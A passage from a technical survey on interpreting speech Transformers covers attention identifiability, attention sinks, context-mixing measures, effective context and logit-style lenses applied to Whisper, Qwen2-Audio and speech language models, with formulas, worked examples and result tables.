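Even with the value vectors known, the output does not determine the weights. Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, proved this for any head whose input is long enough. Take Whisper's encoder, with 1,500 frames and 64-dimensional heads. Put the weights of one attending frame in a row $a$ and the vectors $u_j$ in the rows of a matrix $U$, so that the head's output is $aU$. Adding a row $\delta$ to the weights gives another valid pattern with the same output if

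$$\delta U = 0, \qquad \delta \mathbf{1} = 0, \qquad a + \delta \ge 0.$$

The equation $\delta U = 0$ keeps the output unchanged, $\delta\mathbf{1} = 0$ keeps the sum of the weights at one, and the inequality rules out negative weights. The rank of $U$ is at most 64, so the two equations put at most 65 independent constraints on 1,500 unknowns. At least

$$1500 - 64 - 1 = 1435$$

dimensions remain free. A softmax never gives a weight of exactly zero, so a small enough multiple of any such $\delta$ also satisfies the inequality.

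In the earlier three-frame example, the attention weights have one free dimension, along which they can change without changing the output. The values were 1, 1 and 3, and frame 2's weights on them were 0.245, 0.090 and 0.665. Frames 1 and 2 have the same value, so any split of their combined weight of 0.335 gives the same output, 2.33. Shifting weight between neighbouring frames of a steady vowel probably also has little effect on the output, because their value vectors can be almost identical.

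The proof does not establish whether the head's own queries and keys could produce the alternative weights. Bhardwaj, Majumder and colleagues (2021), in *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification*, point out that the table of scores before the softmax has a rank of at most 64 for a head of this size. For each film review in a sample, they constructed 1,000 alternative patterns of weights, all of which needed a higher rank. The head therefore could not have produced any of them, although Bhardwaj and colleagues conclude that other alternatives may still exist.

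Brunner and colleagues suggest removing the part of the weights that cannot affect the output. What remains, called effective attention, is the projection of $a$ onto the column space of $U$. In the hand-worked example, it is (0.212, 0.212, 0.635), which gives frames 1 and 2 equal weight. These values sum to 1.06, and effective attention can also be negative, so it is no longer a set of proportions. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) proposes a different correction that keeps the weights a probability distribution.

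In the text model BERT, effective and raw attention are identical for inputs of fewer than 64 tokens and differ more as inputs get longer. In the middle layers, the raw weights peak at the token that separates sentences, but the effective weights do not.

### Attention sinks

Text models often place large attention weights on uninformative tokens, a pattern researchers call attention sinks. The usual explanation is that a head's weights have to add up to one, so a head with nothing to contribute still has to attend somewhere, and it can attend to a position whose value vector adds almost nothing to its output.

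Ran-Milo (2026) proved in *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* that this is sometimes the only solution. In the task, a model has to output the average of the earlier tokens when it reaches a trigger token, and zero everywhere else. If a single-layer softmax model put noticeable weight on ordinary tokens at the other positions, it could output zero only by shrinking their value vectors to almost nothing, but then it could not compute their average at the trigger. As the error goes to zero, all the weight at non-trigger positions must therefore move to the fixed start token. For models with several layers, the theorem guarantees only that at least one layer has a sink at some position. A model with ReLU attention, whose weights need not add up to one, can solve the task without a sink.

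Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) traced how sinks arise in large text models in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*. An early feed-forward block adds enormous values to a few coordinates of the first token. Normalisation then turns this state into almost the same vector for every input, which gives the token a nearly constant key. In some heads, most queries match this key better than any other. Sun and colleagues also trained 7-billion-parameter models from scratch to test whether sinks need these enormous values. Adding another normalisation after each block cut the largest activation from 3,818 to 520, but their measure of how common sinks are hardly changed (46.0% against 44.7%). Head size had a much larger effect, and the measure fell to 4.1% with 8 dimensions per head instead of 128.

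Part of this mechanism depends on causal attention. The first token of a text model can attend only to itself, so the first attention block treats it the same way in every sentence. The first frame in HuBERT can attend to the whole recording, so any sinks in speech encoders may form differently. They could plausibly form on silence, since some heads in Yang's study attended more to it and the input to Whisper's encoder has a long stretch of padding after most recordings.

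The evidence on attention sinks in speech so far concerns the language model in audio-language models. *Mitigating Attention Sinks and Massive Activations in Audio-Visual Speech Recognition with LLMs* (Anand, Cappellazzo and colleagues, 2025) studied recognisers that pass audio, video or both to a Llama model. It found sinks at the start token, in the prompt and at the markers around the audio. Only the start-token sink existed before fine-tuning. The hidden states at the new sinks pointed in nearly the same direction as the start token's. Rotating them towards an ordinary token's hidden state removed the sinks, and rotating an ordinary token's hidden state towards the start token's created one.

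Anand and colleagues then added a penalty on this similarity during training. With audio compressed 32-fold, the word error rate fell from 12.9% to 11.5%, but with 4-fold compression it hardly changed (2.62% against 2.61%). They chose the penalty's strength by its results, so the gain may be slightly overstated.

### Is attention an explanation?

Researchers debated what attention weights mean in text models before they understood sinks. In *Attention Is Not Explanation* (2019), Jain and Wallace examined recurrent networks with an attention layer. They found that the weights often correlated poorly with other measures of a word's importance, such as the effect of leaving the word out. For many inputs, they also found very different weights that gave almost the same prediction.

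Wiegreffe and Pinter objected in *Attention Is Not Not Explanation* (2019) that Jain and Wallace had chosen the alternative weights separately for each input, while a trained model has to compute its weights from the text. They therefore trained whole models to make the same predictions with different attention, which worked better on some datasets than on others. When they supplied attention weights to a simpler classifier, the weights from normal training were more useful than those from the adversarial models.

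Jain and Wallace expected an explanation to be the only one that fits the prediction, while Wiegreffe and Pinter accepted that a prediction can have several. Like Wiegreffe and Pinter's reply, Bhardwaj and colleagues' objection to Brunner's proof concerns which weights the model could have produced. Neither Jain and Wallace's experiments nor Wiegreffe and Pinter's settle whether attention weights explain a speech Transformer's predictions, because residual connections and feed-forward blocks also affect what a frame contains.

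### Measures of context mixing

Several measures try to include what attention maps omit. Attention rollout, which Abnar and Zuidema proposed in 2020, follows attention through all the layers. It averages the maps of a layer's heads, mixes the result equally with the identity matrix to represent the residual connection, and multiplies the layers together:

$$\tilde A^{(l)} = \tfrac{1}{2}A^{(l)} + \tfrac{1}{2}I, \qquad R = \tilde A^{(L)} \cdots \tilde A^{(2)}\tilde A^{(1)}$$

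Entry $R_{ij}$ estimates how much of input $j$ reaches position $i$ in the top layer. Rollout ignores the value vectors and assumes an equal split between attention and the residual connection.

Value-weighted norms use the length of the vector that a head adds, as in the French example:

$$S^{\text{norm}}_{i \leftarrow j} = \big\| \alpha_{ij}\, v_j W_O \big\|$$

With several heads, an analyst can either add their vectors and take the length of the sum, or take the length of each head's vector and average the lengths. Only the first method accounts for heads that cancel each other out.

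Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2021), in *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models*, extended this measure to the whole attention step. They split the new state into a part $c_i$ from other positions and a part $p_i$ from position $i$ itself, which includes the old state $x_i$:

$$c_i = \sum_{j \ne i}\sum_h \alpha^h_{ij}\, v^h_j W^h_O, \qquad p_i = x_i + \sum_h \alpha^h_{ii}\, v^h_i W^h_O, \qquad r_i = \frac{\|c_i\|}{\|c_i\| + \|p_i\|}$$

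In a post-norm model such as BERT, both parts also pass through the linear part of the normalisation before the analyst measures them. The mixing ratio $r_i$ is much lower than attention weights suggest. These are averages for two text models on Wikipedia passages:

| What the measure includes | BERT-base | RoBERTa-base |
|---|---|---|
| attention weights | 97.1% | 95.8% |
| attention weights and value vectors | 85.2% | 84.4% |
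| attention weights and an equal residual share, as in rollout | 48.6% | 47.9% |
| attention weights, value vectors and the actual residual vector | 22.3% | 19.6% |
| all of these and normalisation | 18.8% | 16.2% |

The figures in the top row are high partly because the passages were long. They averaged 122 tokens, and at that length a token that spread its attention equally would give 99% of it to other positions. With Whisper's 1,500 frames, the share would be 99.9%.

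The difference between the lower rows compounds over layers. If half of every state came from other positions at each of 12 layers, only 1/4,096 of the final state would have stayed at its own position throughout. If 18.8% came from other positions at each layer, that share would be about 8%. This rough calculation ignores the feed-forward blocks.

Context can be important even when the mixing ratio is low. If the frame of "livres" in the example starts as $x_i = (3, 0)$, then $c_i = (0.08, 0.30)$ and $p_i = (3.05, 0)$. The mixing ratio is only 9%, but the information that the noun is plural is entirely in $c_i$.

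Value zeroing measures the effect of a position on the output of the whole layer, including the feed-forward block. *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (2023), an earlier paper by Mohebbi and the same three colleagues, introduced it. The analyst sets the value vectors of position $j$ to zero in every head, recomputes the layer, and compares the new output $\tilde x_i^{\neg j}$ with the original $\tilde x_i$:

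$$S^{\text{VZ}}_{i \leftarrow j} = 1 - \cos\big(\tilde x_i,\ \tilde x_i^{\neg j}\big)$$

(The formula in the later speech paper omits the "1 −", which would give the highest score to positions that have no effect.) The queries and keys stay the same, so the attention weights do too. Deleting the whole input vector would also change the weights, so the comparison would mix two effects.

Mohebbi and colleagues tested value zeroing on English sentences in which one word, the cue, determines the grammatical form of a masked word. In "Jeffrey has not passed these museums", for example, the cue "museums" requires "these" rather than "this". BERT predicted the right form 96% of the time, so it must have used the cue. Raw attention gave the cue less weight than random scores did. Value-weighted norms did better, but the cue again seemed to have little influence when the residual connection and normalisation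 were included. Of the context-mixing measures, value zeroing gave the cue the highest share of influence across all layers.

Cosine distance is better for finding the most influential word than for comparing the sizes of influences. In the French example, without normalisation and the feed-forward block, zeroing "les" gives a distance of 0.0046 and zeroing the pause gives 0.000003, although the vector contributed by "les" is only about four times as long. Zeroing the pause gives almost no distance because the pause adds a vector nearly parallel to the frame's own state, which changes the state's length but hardly its direction. For small changes of direction, the distance also grows with the square of the angle, so a word that turns the state twice as far scores four times as high.

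### Silent plurals in five recognisers

Mohebbi and colleagues applied these measures to speech using the French homophones. They searched the test recordings of Common Voice for words whose singular and plural sound the same and whose number is clear from one other word. In 720 of the 1,000 utterances they selected, an article or other determiner marks the number of a noun. In 257, a pronoun marks the number of a verb, and in the remaining 23, a determiner and noun together do. They call the informative word the cue and the ambiguous one the target.

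They tested the base, small and medium versions of Whisper, and two 24-layer models from the wav2vec 2.0 family with a CTC output layer. XLSR-53 was trained on 56,000 hours of speech in 53 languages, and the model they call XLSR-1 on 7,000 hours of French. All five models transcribed both the cue and the target correctly in every selected utterance, so the results describe how the models get agreement right and may not explain their mistakes.

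For each layer and measure, the researchers computed how much each word contributes to the target and scaled the scores to add up to one. The cue's share of this total is the cue contribution. In XLSR-53, it peaked clearly at layers 10, 12 and 15 when measured with value-weighted norms and value zeroing, while in an untrained copy it was low and flat. In the encoder of Whisper-medium, the cue contribution was barely higher than in an untrained copy, apart from small increases in layers 19–21 and 23–24. It was much higher in the decoder, especially in self-attention over the text Whisper had already generated. Raw attention was nearly uniform and showed little of these patterns.

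These scores cover one layer at a time, so they can miss indirect routes. If layer 5 copied the plural from "les" to an adjective, and layer 10 copied it from the adjective to the noun, the cue's share in the noun would be low at both layers. A low score in Whisper's encoder therefore does not show that grammatical number never reaches the noun there.

As a check, Mohebbi and colleagues trained linear probes to tell singular from plural targets. For both XLSR models, accuracy rose sharply in the middle layers, notably at layer 10, where the cue contribution was also high. For Whisper's encoders, accuracy rose gradually, with a jump at layer 20 in the medium model, so these encoders do represent number to some extent. Probes on the decoders were almost perfect, but this is not evidence that training taught the decoders agreement, because probes on untrained decoders were also very accurate.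 The decoder receives the written word as input, and "livre" and "livres" are spelled differently, so a probe can get the number from the spelling.

The last experiment changed the input and measured how far the model's confidence in the correct target fell:

| Change | CTC models | Whisper |
|---|---|---|
| silence the cue in the audio | large drop | little change |
| replace the cue in the written text with an unknown token | does not apply | large drop |
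| do both | does not apply | large drop |

The CTC models receive no written text, so silencing "les" removes their only evidence that the books are plural, and the drop shows that they depend on it. Whisper still has the written "les" when the spoken one is missing, so the small change is unsurprising. Replacing the written word is the better test because the spoken cue remains. Whisper's confidence still fell, so its decoder does not fully recover the grammatical number from the audio. Some of the drop could come from the strange token itself, and replacing a word unrelated to the target would show how much.

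Together, the three experiments are good evidence that CTC encoders use the spoken cue to spell the target, while Whisper relies mainly on its own earlier text. Mohebbi and colleagues suggest that the written word is easier for the decoder to use. The difference between encoder and decoder probes was smaller in larger Whisper models, so a larger encoder may make more use of the spoken cue.

### How far context reaches

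Context-mixing measures assign influence to particular words within a layer. Another approach measures how much of the surrounding input audio affects a frame. *Effective Context in Neural Speech Models* (Meng, Goldwater and Tang, 2025) calls this the effective context, distinguishes it from the context that the architecture makes available, and measures it in two ways.

In the truncation method, the analyst cuts away everything more than $W$ frames from frame $t$ and checks how much the hidden state changes:

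$$d\Big( \big[f(x_1, \dots, x_T)\big]_t,\ \big[f(x_{t-W}, \dots, x_{t+W})\big]_t \Big)$$

Here $f$ is the model up to some layer and $d$ is a distance or the change in a probe's error rate. For HuBERT Base, windows of 2 seconds or more gave about the same phone error rates as whole recordings, which averaged 7.8 seconds. The hidden states stabilized at 4 seconds, so Meng and colleagues estimated the effective context to be about 2 seconds on either side. The analyst has to choose the window's shape before truncating, and very short clips differ from the recordings HuBERT was trained on.

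The Jacobian method leaves the recording whole. It measures how strongly a tiny change to frame $\tau$ of the input would affect the hidden state at frame $t$, then adds up this influence over all frames and utterances for each time difference $\sigma$:

$$s(t,\tau) = \left\| \frac{\partial h_t}{\partial x_\tau} \right\|_F, \qquad S(\sigma) \propto \sum_{\text{utterances}} \sum_t s(t, t+\sigma), \qquad \sum_\sigma S(\sigma) = 1$$

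Meng and colleagues first applied this measure to six-layer Transformers they had trained with labels. A model that tracked pitch used the least context, one that identified phones used more, and one that identified words used the most. One would expect this order from the tasks, which makes the measure more credible.

For the Base versions of wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT and WavLM, the derivatives were taken with respect to the output of the convolutional layers, so the results describe only the Transformer layers. Influence fell steeply and almost symmetrically on both sides of the current frame. The share of influence that comes from other frames, $1 - S(0)$, rose from layer 1 to layer 7 and then levelled off below the value for the labelled phone model. This share also rose with depth in an untrained Transformer but stayed lower, so training increased the use of context. Layers that used more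 context generally gave lower error rates for phones and words. The exceptions were the last two layers of wav2vec 2.0, which also behave unusually in layer profiles.

Distinguishing near from distant context requires the full curve of $S(\sigma)$. The share $1 - S(0)$ is the same for a layer that takes 80% of its influence from the two frames on either side as for one that takes 80% from frames spread over several seconds.

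If HuBERT uses little distant context, it should work on live speech without retraining. Meng and colleagues tested this with a phone probe on layer 9. The probe's error rate was 11.9% with full recordings and 12.5% with all of the past but only 400 milliseconds of the future. Limiting the past to 2 seconds raised the error rate by 1.5 or 1.8 percentage points over the rate with full recordings (the paper gives both figures).

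Phones depend mostly on nearby sound, so this test may underestimate how much context other tasks need. The Jacobian curve also averages over all frames, so it can hide long-range dependencies that matter at only a few of them. For example, a recogniser with a short average effective context could still need the article "les" from half a second earlier to spell a silent plural.

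## Lenses: reading intermediate layers as text

A lens turns the hidden states of an earlier layer into text. It does this by applying the component that most recognisers and language models use to turn their last layer's states into text. The output is a list of likely words, or a whole transcript, for each layer. Context-mixing measures can show that a frame of "livres" depends on the article "les", but not what the frame's hidden state contains. A probe can show this only for a property the analyst has chosen and labelled in advance, whereas a lens needs no labels. A lens's output is easy to read but can be badly misleading, because the component receives only last-layer states during training.

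### The logit lens and two corrections

A text model scores the next token in two steps. It applies the final normalisation, $\mathrm{LN}_f$, to the last hidden state and multiplies the result by an output matrix $W_U$, which has one column for each token in the vocabulary. The logit lens, which dates from 2020, does the same with the state of layer $l$:

$$p^{(l)} = \mathrm{softmax}\big(\mathrm{LN}_f(h^{(l)})\,W_U\big)$$

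In a pre-norm model, the final state is the state of layer $l$ plus everything that the later blocks add. The lens therefore shows what the model would output if the later layers added nothing. This resembles the final output if those layers mostly strengthen a prediction already present in layer $l$. But an early layer can store a word's identity in directions that have no effect when multiplied by the output matrix, and a later layer can move it to directions that do.

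Suppose a model chooses between "bat" and "pat". The score for "bat" is the first coordinate of the state, and the score for "pat" is the same number with the opposite sign. At an early layer, the state is $(-2, 1)$ for "bat" and $(-2, -1)$ for "pat". Later layers remove the constant $-2$ and add three times the second coordinate to the first. Leaving out normalisation, the probabilities of "bat" are:

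| Spoken word | Early state | Logit lens | Final state | Final output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "bat" | (−2, 1) | 1.8% | (3, 1) | 99.8% |
| "pat" | (−2, −1) | 1.8% | (−3, −1) | 0.2% |

The early states distinguish the two words perfectly, but the logit lens gives a confident "pat" for both.

*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Furman and colleagues, 2023) calls this kind of change between layers representational drift. The tuned lens corrects for it with a matrix $A_l$ and a vector $b_l$ for each layer:

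$$p^{(l)} = \mathrm{softmax}\big(\mathrm{LN}_f(h^{(l)}A_l + b_l)\,W_U\big)$$

Training keeps the model frozen and adjusts $A_l$ and $b_l$ to bring the lens output as close as possible to the model's final output. In the example, $b_l = (2, 0)$ would cancel the constant, and $A_l$ would move the second coordinate into the first. For one sample text, the logit lens gave no interpretable output before layer 21 of the text model GPT-Neo-2.7B, while the tuned lens did.

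A tuned lens is a linear probe trained with the model's own predictions as labels. Like any probe, it can learn a correlation that the model doesn't use. Belrose and colleagues checked for this with causal experiments and found that the features with the most influence on the lens output also influence the model.

The Jacobian lens, which Gurnee and colleagues proposed in 2026, calculates its correction from the model's derivatives. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) gives the formula, which in row-vector notation is

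$$J^{(l)} = \mathbb{E}_{x,\,t,\,t' \ge t}\left[\frac{\partial h_{t'}^{(L)}}{\partial h_t^{(l)}}\right], \qquad p^{(l)} = \mathrm{softmax}\big(\mathrm{LN}_f(h^{(l)}J^{(l)})\,W_U\big).$$

The matrix $J^{(l)}$ contains the average effect of a small change at layer $l$ on the final states at the same and later positions. In the example, this lens would give "bat" a probability of 88% for the first state and almost 0% for the second. Both results are correct, but the lens has no term that cancels the constant, so a larger constant would cause errors. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) cautions that the output of a Jacobian lens describes what a state tends to make the model produce, but is not evidence that the model uses that content.

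*Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026) extends the method to the image encoder by computing derivatives through the whole language model. The same calculation would work for an audio encoder.

### When the decoder settles on a token

Whisper's decoder and the language model in Qwen2-Audio both output text tokens, so the logit lens applies to them unchanged. Glazer and colleagues used it on 100 Common Voice recordings in each of six languages. On average, the token that the model finally chose had a low probability until about layer 20, after which it rose steeply. They also measured the saturation layer, the first layer from which the top token matches the final choice and no longer changes:

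$$l_t^* = \min\Big\{\, l : \arg\max p_t^{(k)} = \arg\max p_t^{(L)} \ \text{ for all } k \ge l \,\Big\}$$

Whisper tended to reach this point earlier than Qwen2-Audio, even though Qwen2-Audio generally gave the chosen token a higher probability.

The lens may fail in the early layers, so the decoder could identify the word before layer 20 without the lens showing it. At Whisper's first layer, the top token had a probability of about 1, which then fell towards zero over the next layers. The decoder is unlikely to identify a word after one layer and lose it a few layers later. A more plausible explanation is a constant component that happens to match one column of the output matrix, like the −2 in the example. A tuned lens could help to show whether the decoder identifies the word late or represents it earlier in different coordinates.

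Glazer and colleagues also compared the sound of the top five tokens at each layer with that of the final choice. From about layer 25, the candidates sounded much more like the final choice. This is partly automatic, because once the final choice is among the five, its distance from itself is zero. The token after the current one was also among the lens's top ten from about layer 21 in Qwen2-Audio and about layer 29 in Whisper.

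Two models can differ greatly under the logit lens even if a probe finds similar information in them. *Resurfacing Paralinguistic Awareness in Large Audio Language Models* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared Qwen2.5-Omni and Kimi-Audio, two 28-layer audio-language models, on spoken commands such as turning on a light. In both, a linear probe for the speaker's intent improved sharply at layer 7 and got worse from layer 15. The logit lens counted as correct if the model's final token was among its top three predictions. It was correct 40% of the time in Qwen2.5-Omni's middle layers, but never before layer 19 in Kimi-Audio. These results don't contradict each other, because the probe predicts the intent and the lens predicts the final token. But an analyst who used only the lens might conclude that Kimi-Audio did nothing relevant before layer 19.

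### Letters from early encoder layers

In a CTC recogniser, the corresponding lens applies the linear output layer to frames from earlier layers. *Human-like Linguistic Biases in Neural Speech Models* (de Heer Kloots and Zuidema, 2024) introduced this CTC-lens in a study of wav2vec 2.0. English words can begin with "tr" and "sl" but not with "tl" or "sr", and human listeners take this into account when they hear a sound between [l] and [r]. The researchers synthesised such sounds in 11 steps from [l] to [r] and put different consonants before them. The Base model, fine-tuned to transcribe English, showed a similar bias, switching from "L" to "R" at step 4 after [t] and at step 6 after [s].

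To find where the bias arises, De Heer Kloots and Zuidema compared the CTC-lens with a probe and with cosine similarities to clear examples of each sound. All three methods showed some bias in the self-supervised Base model, and in the cosine similarities it began at about layer 4 or 5. In the Large models, the CTC-lens results differed from those of the other two methods. They suggest that the information was already present in earlier layers but only the final layers convert it into a form that the output layer can map to letters.

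*The Anatomy of an ASR Hallucination* (Sayed, Singh and colleagues, 2026) found a more extreme case in two Conformer recognisers, an 18-block model with a CTC output layer and a 17-block model with a transducer, an output network that also takes into account the text so far. Neither produced usable text before its last block. The CTC model's word error rate was at least 108% at every earlier block (it can exceed 100% because inserted words count as errors), then dropped to its normal 7.85% on clean speech. The early blocks of the transducer model mostly produced no text.

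But a linear probe could predict the CTC model's frame-by-frame output with 81% accuracy two blocks before the end, and with 92% accuracy one block before. CTC models output blanks for many frames, so the baseline for these scores is the share of frames with the most common label. The 99% accuracy at the last block is almost guaranteed, because the labels come from a linear layer applied to the same states. Even so, the probe results suggest that much of the information was present before the output layer could turn it into text. A difference in scale is unlikely to explain why the output layer couldn't do so earlier, because every block of these models ends with normalisation.

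Sayed and colleagues also ran their lens at the last block, where it should change nothing. The CTC model's error rate matched its normal rate exactly. The transducer's was 2.3 to 12.5 percentage points too high, and a control experiment showed that the difference came from how the software passed in the states. The same test can find such problems in any lens with little effort.

### Encoder states through the decoder

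Whisper's encoder has no output matrix for text. Langedijk, Mohebbi and colleagues (2023), in *DecoderLens*, therefore pass all the frames of an intermediate encoder layer to the decoder, which transcribes them as if they came from the last layer:

$$\mathrm{DecoderLens}(x, l) = \mathrm{Dec}\big(\mathrm{LN}_f(H^{(l)})\big)$$

Glazer and colleagues used the same procedure under the name Encoder Lens and found that the decoder hardly produced coherent text without the final normalisation. Langedijk and colleagues tested three sizes of Whisper on 100 sentences in each of nine languages. Glazer and colleagues tested Whisper-large-v3 and Qwen2-Audio on 400 recordings in English, Spanish and Chinese.

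| Model | Encoder layers | Typical output |
|---|---|---|
| Whisper-medium | 1–7 | nothing |
| | 8–11 | a few unrelated words |
| | 12–13 | long, repetitive, unrelated text |
| | 15–24 | mostly correct transcript |
| Whisper-large-v3 | 0–22 | nothing or punctuation |
| | 20–27 | sometimes a fluent sentence that starts correctly |
| | 27–30 | repetition loops, in about 60% of recordings |
| | 31–32 | correct transcript |
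| Qwen2-Audio | 0–27 | mostly stock phrases and unrelated text |
| | 28–32 | mostly correct transcript |

The layer numbers for Whisper-medium come from one example sentence, but Langedijk and colleagues report the same pattern for most recordings. In that example, the text decoded from layer 15 had "news" where the speaker said "in use", and the text from layer 21 had the correct words.

For example, when a speaker said "Yes, I need repose", layer 26 of Whisper-large-v3 gave the fluent but wrong sentence "Yes, I need to go to the bathroom". For a Spanish recording that begins "Todo el día", layer 27 of Qwen2-Audio similarly gave an English sentence about a film's director of photography called Todd Elmore. In both cases, the decoder received some information about the first sounds and then continued with likely text.

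Qwen2-Audio's most common stock phrase was "Kids are talking by the door", a sentence that actors repeat in a well-known collection of emotional speech. Glazer and colleagues found it for 390 of the 400 recordings, whatever the language, and conclude that the model outputs memorised training data when it is uncertain. They counted a recording if the phrase appeared at any layer. Each recording has 33 outputs, one per layer, so if the layers were independent, the phrase would need to appear in only 11% of outputs to reach this total. In the Spanish example, though, it appeared at 15 of the 33 layers.

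### The encoder's state or the decoder's reaction?

A Spanish recording contains nothing about children at a door, so the stock phrase must come from the language model. The empty outputs and the loops are harder to interpret. They could mean that the encoder does not yet represent the words at that layer, or that it represents them in a form the decoder cannot use.

Several results support the second explanation. Langedijk and colleagues also trained a small encoder-decoder model to solve logic puzzles. When they gave its decoder random noise instead of encoder states, it still produced well-formed answers, with the variables and their truth values in the right order. Fluent output is therefore weak evidence that the encoder state contains anything meaningful. The state can also contain information when the output is empty. At layer 20 of Whisper-large-v3, the lens usually gave no words,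 but Glazer and colleagues' accent probe was already right 79% of the time.

The comparison between Whisper and Qwen2-Audio is the strongest evidence. At layers 28 to 30, Whisper's decoder often got stuck in loops, while Qwen2-Audio's language model usually produced a good transcript. Glazer and colleagues describe Qwen2-Audio's encoder as a frozen copy of Whisper's. If this is correct, the two models have identical encoder states for the same recording, so the loops can't mean that the words are missing from these states, and the difference would have to come from the component that decodes them.

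Langedijk and colleagues found that transcripts become readable at earlier encoder layers than English translations, and interpret this as a sign that the encoder encodes the information for transcription earlier. Whisper's encoder receives no instruction about the task, so its states are the same for both tasks. The layer at which usable text appears therefore depends on the decoder's task as well as on what the states contain.

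A correct transcript is much more informative than a wrong one, because a decoder is very unlikely to produce a whole sentence correctly without the audio. Individual correct words are weaker evidence, since the decoder can fill gaps from context. One could test whether a wrong output reflects the recording by giving the decoder the layer's average state, or noise with the same mean and covariance. Any phrase that still appears comes from the decoder itself. Langedijk and colleagues suggest that a learned correction, as in the tuned lens, could reduce the mismatch between the intermediate layer and the decoder.

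### Implicit transcription

Some language models both receive and produce speech. *Interleaved Speech Language Models Latently Work In Text* (Sternberg, Maimon and Adi, 2026) studies models that represent speech as a sequence of units. There are 500 possible units, found by clustering the hidden states of a HuBERT model. In interleaved training, some words of a sentence appear as speech units and others as text, and the model learns to predict the next token, whether speech or text. No word appears in both forms within a sequence, so the model never directly learns to transcribe.

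Sternberg and colleagues used the logit lens to add up the probabilities of all text tokens and of all speech tokens at each layer. In a model built on Llama 3.2, which has 28 layers, speech tokens dominated up to about layer 2, text tokens from there to layer 25, and speech tokens again in the last layers. The text vocabulary is far larger, which could inflate its total, but the pattern remained when they counted only the 200 most likely tokens. When the input was text, the predictions stayed in the text vocabulary at every layer.

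To test whether this text matches the spoken words, they used three methods. The logit lens ranks all the tokens in the vocabulary. The latent lens ranks words by cosine similarity. It averages the hidden states of each word over many written sentences and looks for the averages closest to the speech state at the same layer. The third method is a linear probe. A word $w$ counts as recovered if its first text token $y_w$ is among the top $k$ candidates at any layer and at any of the speech positions $S(w)$ that the word covers:

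$$\mathrm{Recall@}k = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|}\sum_{w \in \mathcal{D}} \mathbb{1}\Big[\exists\, l \le L,\ i \in S(w)\ \text{ such that }\ y_w \in \mathrm{Top}_k\big(p_i^{(l)}\big)\Big]$$

The test set had 282 short synthetic prompts, such as "The capital of France is", and 2,100 recordings of natural speech. The table gives recall in the top ten, in percent, for the released Llama model, with the scores of a control in brackets:

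| Method | Spoken word, prompts | Spoken word, natural speech | Next word, prompts | Next word, natural speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | 61.9 | 71.7 | 23.9 | 27.1 |
| Latent lens | 68.1 (14.8) | 40.3 (6.3) | 41.2 (11.3) | 20.0 (6.4) |
| Linear probe | 87.7 (9.3) | 89.4 (8.2) | 30.6 (6.8) | 57.4 (6.7) |

The control is needed because common words can reach the top ten whatever the speaker says. For each spoken word, Sternberg and colleagues drew 20 other words of similar frequency and scored them the same way. They plotted the control scores for the logit lens, and these were again much lower than the scores for the spoken words.

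The control score also benefits from taking the best result across layers and positions. Half of the words covered six or fewer speech tokens. With six tokens and 28 layers, a word has 168 chances to count as recovered. Even if an unrelated word reached the top ten only once in 1,000 chances, it would be recovered in $1 - 0.999^{168}$, or about 15%, of cases, which is close to the highest control score in the table.

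Stricter rules about where the word had to appear lowered the logit lens score but did not remove the effect. Recall for the prompts fell from 61.7% when any position counted to 33.9% at the word's last speech token and 9.2% at its first. When the right word appeared at a layer, it was usually at only one or two positions, and only 38% of the recovered words stayed in the top ten for at least five consecutive layers.

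The three methods cannot be compared directly, because they choose from different sets of candidates. The probe also had an advantage on natural speech because it was trained on People's Speech, one of the seven natural collections in the test. It recovered 71% of next words there but only 39% to 58% in the other six.

### Where the text comes from

Sternberg and colleagues trained further versions of the Llama model to find out what produces implicit transcription. They measured all of them with the logit lens:

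| Starting weights | Training data | Spoken word in top ten |
|---|---|---|
| text model | one-third interleaved | 48.75% |
| text model | two-thirds interleaved | 49.06% |
| text model | five-sixths interleaved | 2.66% |
| text model | speech and text, not interleaved | 3.75% |
| text model | speech only | 0.16% |
| random | one-third interleaved | 2.19% |
| random | speech and text, not interleaved | 5.78% |

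The 3.75% without interleaving is most fairly compared with the 48.75% of their own interleaved model, rather than the 61.9% of the released one. The difference is still very large, at 45 percentage points. They conclude that implicit transcription needs both a pre-trained text model and interleaved data.

The model with five-sixths interleaved data doesn't fit this explanation easily, since it had both and still scored only 2.66%. Sternberg and colleagues suggest that it saw too little pure speech and text. Alternatively, it may represent the words in directions that its output matrix doesn't map to those words. The same could be true of the models without interleaving. Running the probe or the latent lens on all seven versions would show whether each one lacks the words themselves or only their alignment with the vocabulary.

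Some errors support the view that the text comes from the sound. Partway through a word, the logit lens gave "king" for "kingdom", "why" for "white" and "pack" for "Pakistan". In another case, it gave "line" for "lime". A model that predicted words only from context would not be expected to make these mistakes.

The lens output also included words that nobody had spoken, such as "London" during "The capital of the United Kingdom is". At the last word of a prompt, the correct answer ranked in the top ten in 41.6% of cases. The frequency control is weaker here because it does not account for topic. More than a third of the prompts concern numbers, and a state that represents "one plus one" may favour all small numbers. A better control would use wrong answers from the same category, such as other capitals.

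Models with more implicit transcription also tended to prefer true statements to false ones, with a rank correlation of 0.70. The reported p-value implies a sample of 14 models. These differ in size, data and starting weights, so better training could explain both tendencies. Sternberg and colleagues treat the result as an association and acknowledge that none of their methods shows that the model uses the text.

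### A middle-layer workspace and the waveform swap

Gurnee and colleagues used the Jacobian lens to argue that text models have a workspace in their middle layers, where concepts are readable as words and available to many later computations. Fan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Read the Mind of an Audio LLM?*, looked for a similar workspace in Qwen3-Omni, an audio-language model whose language part has 48 layers. They used the logit lens and described the Jacobian lens as a more faithful tool for future work.

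Fan and colleagues' most striking example is a clip with a question about which president had to resign. At the audio positions, the top tokens included "water" and "gate" next to each other, "scandal", "president" and "Nixon". When they asked the model to transcribe the clip, the result was garbled, so they argue that the lens shows an inference rather than a transcript. They acknowledge that a failed transcription does not prove the words were absent from the clip. Across 948 English clips, 38.5% of the real words among the top tokens were Chinese.

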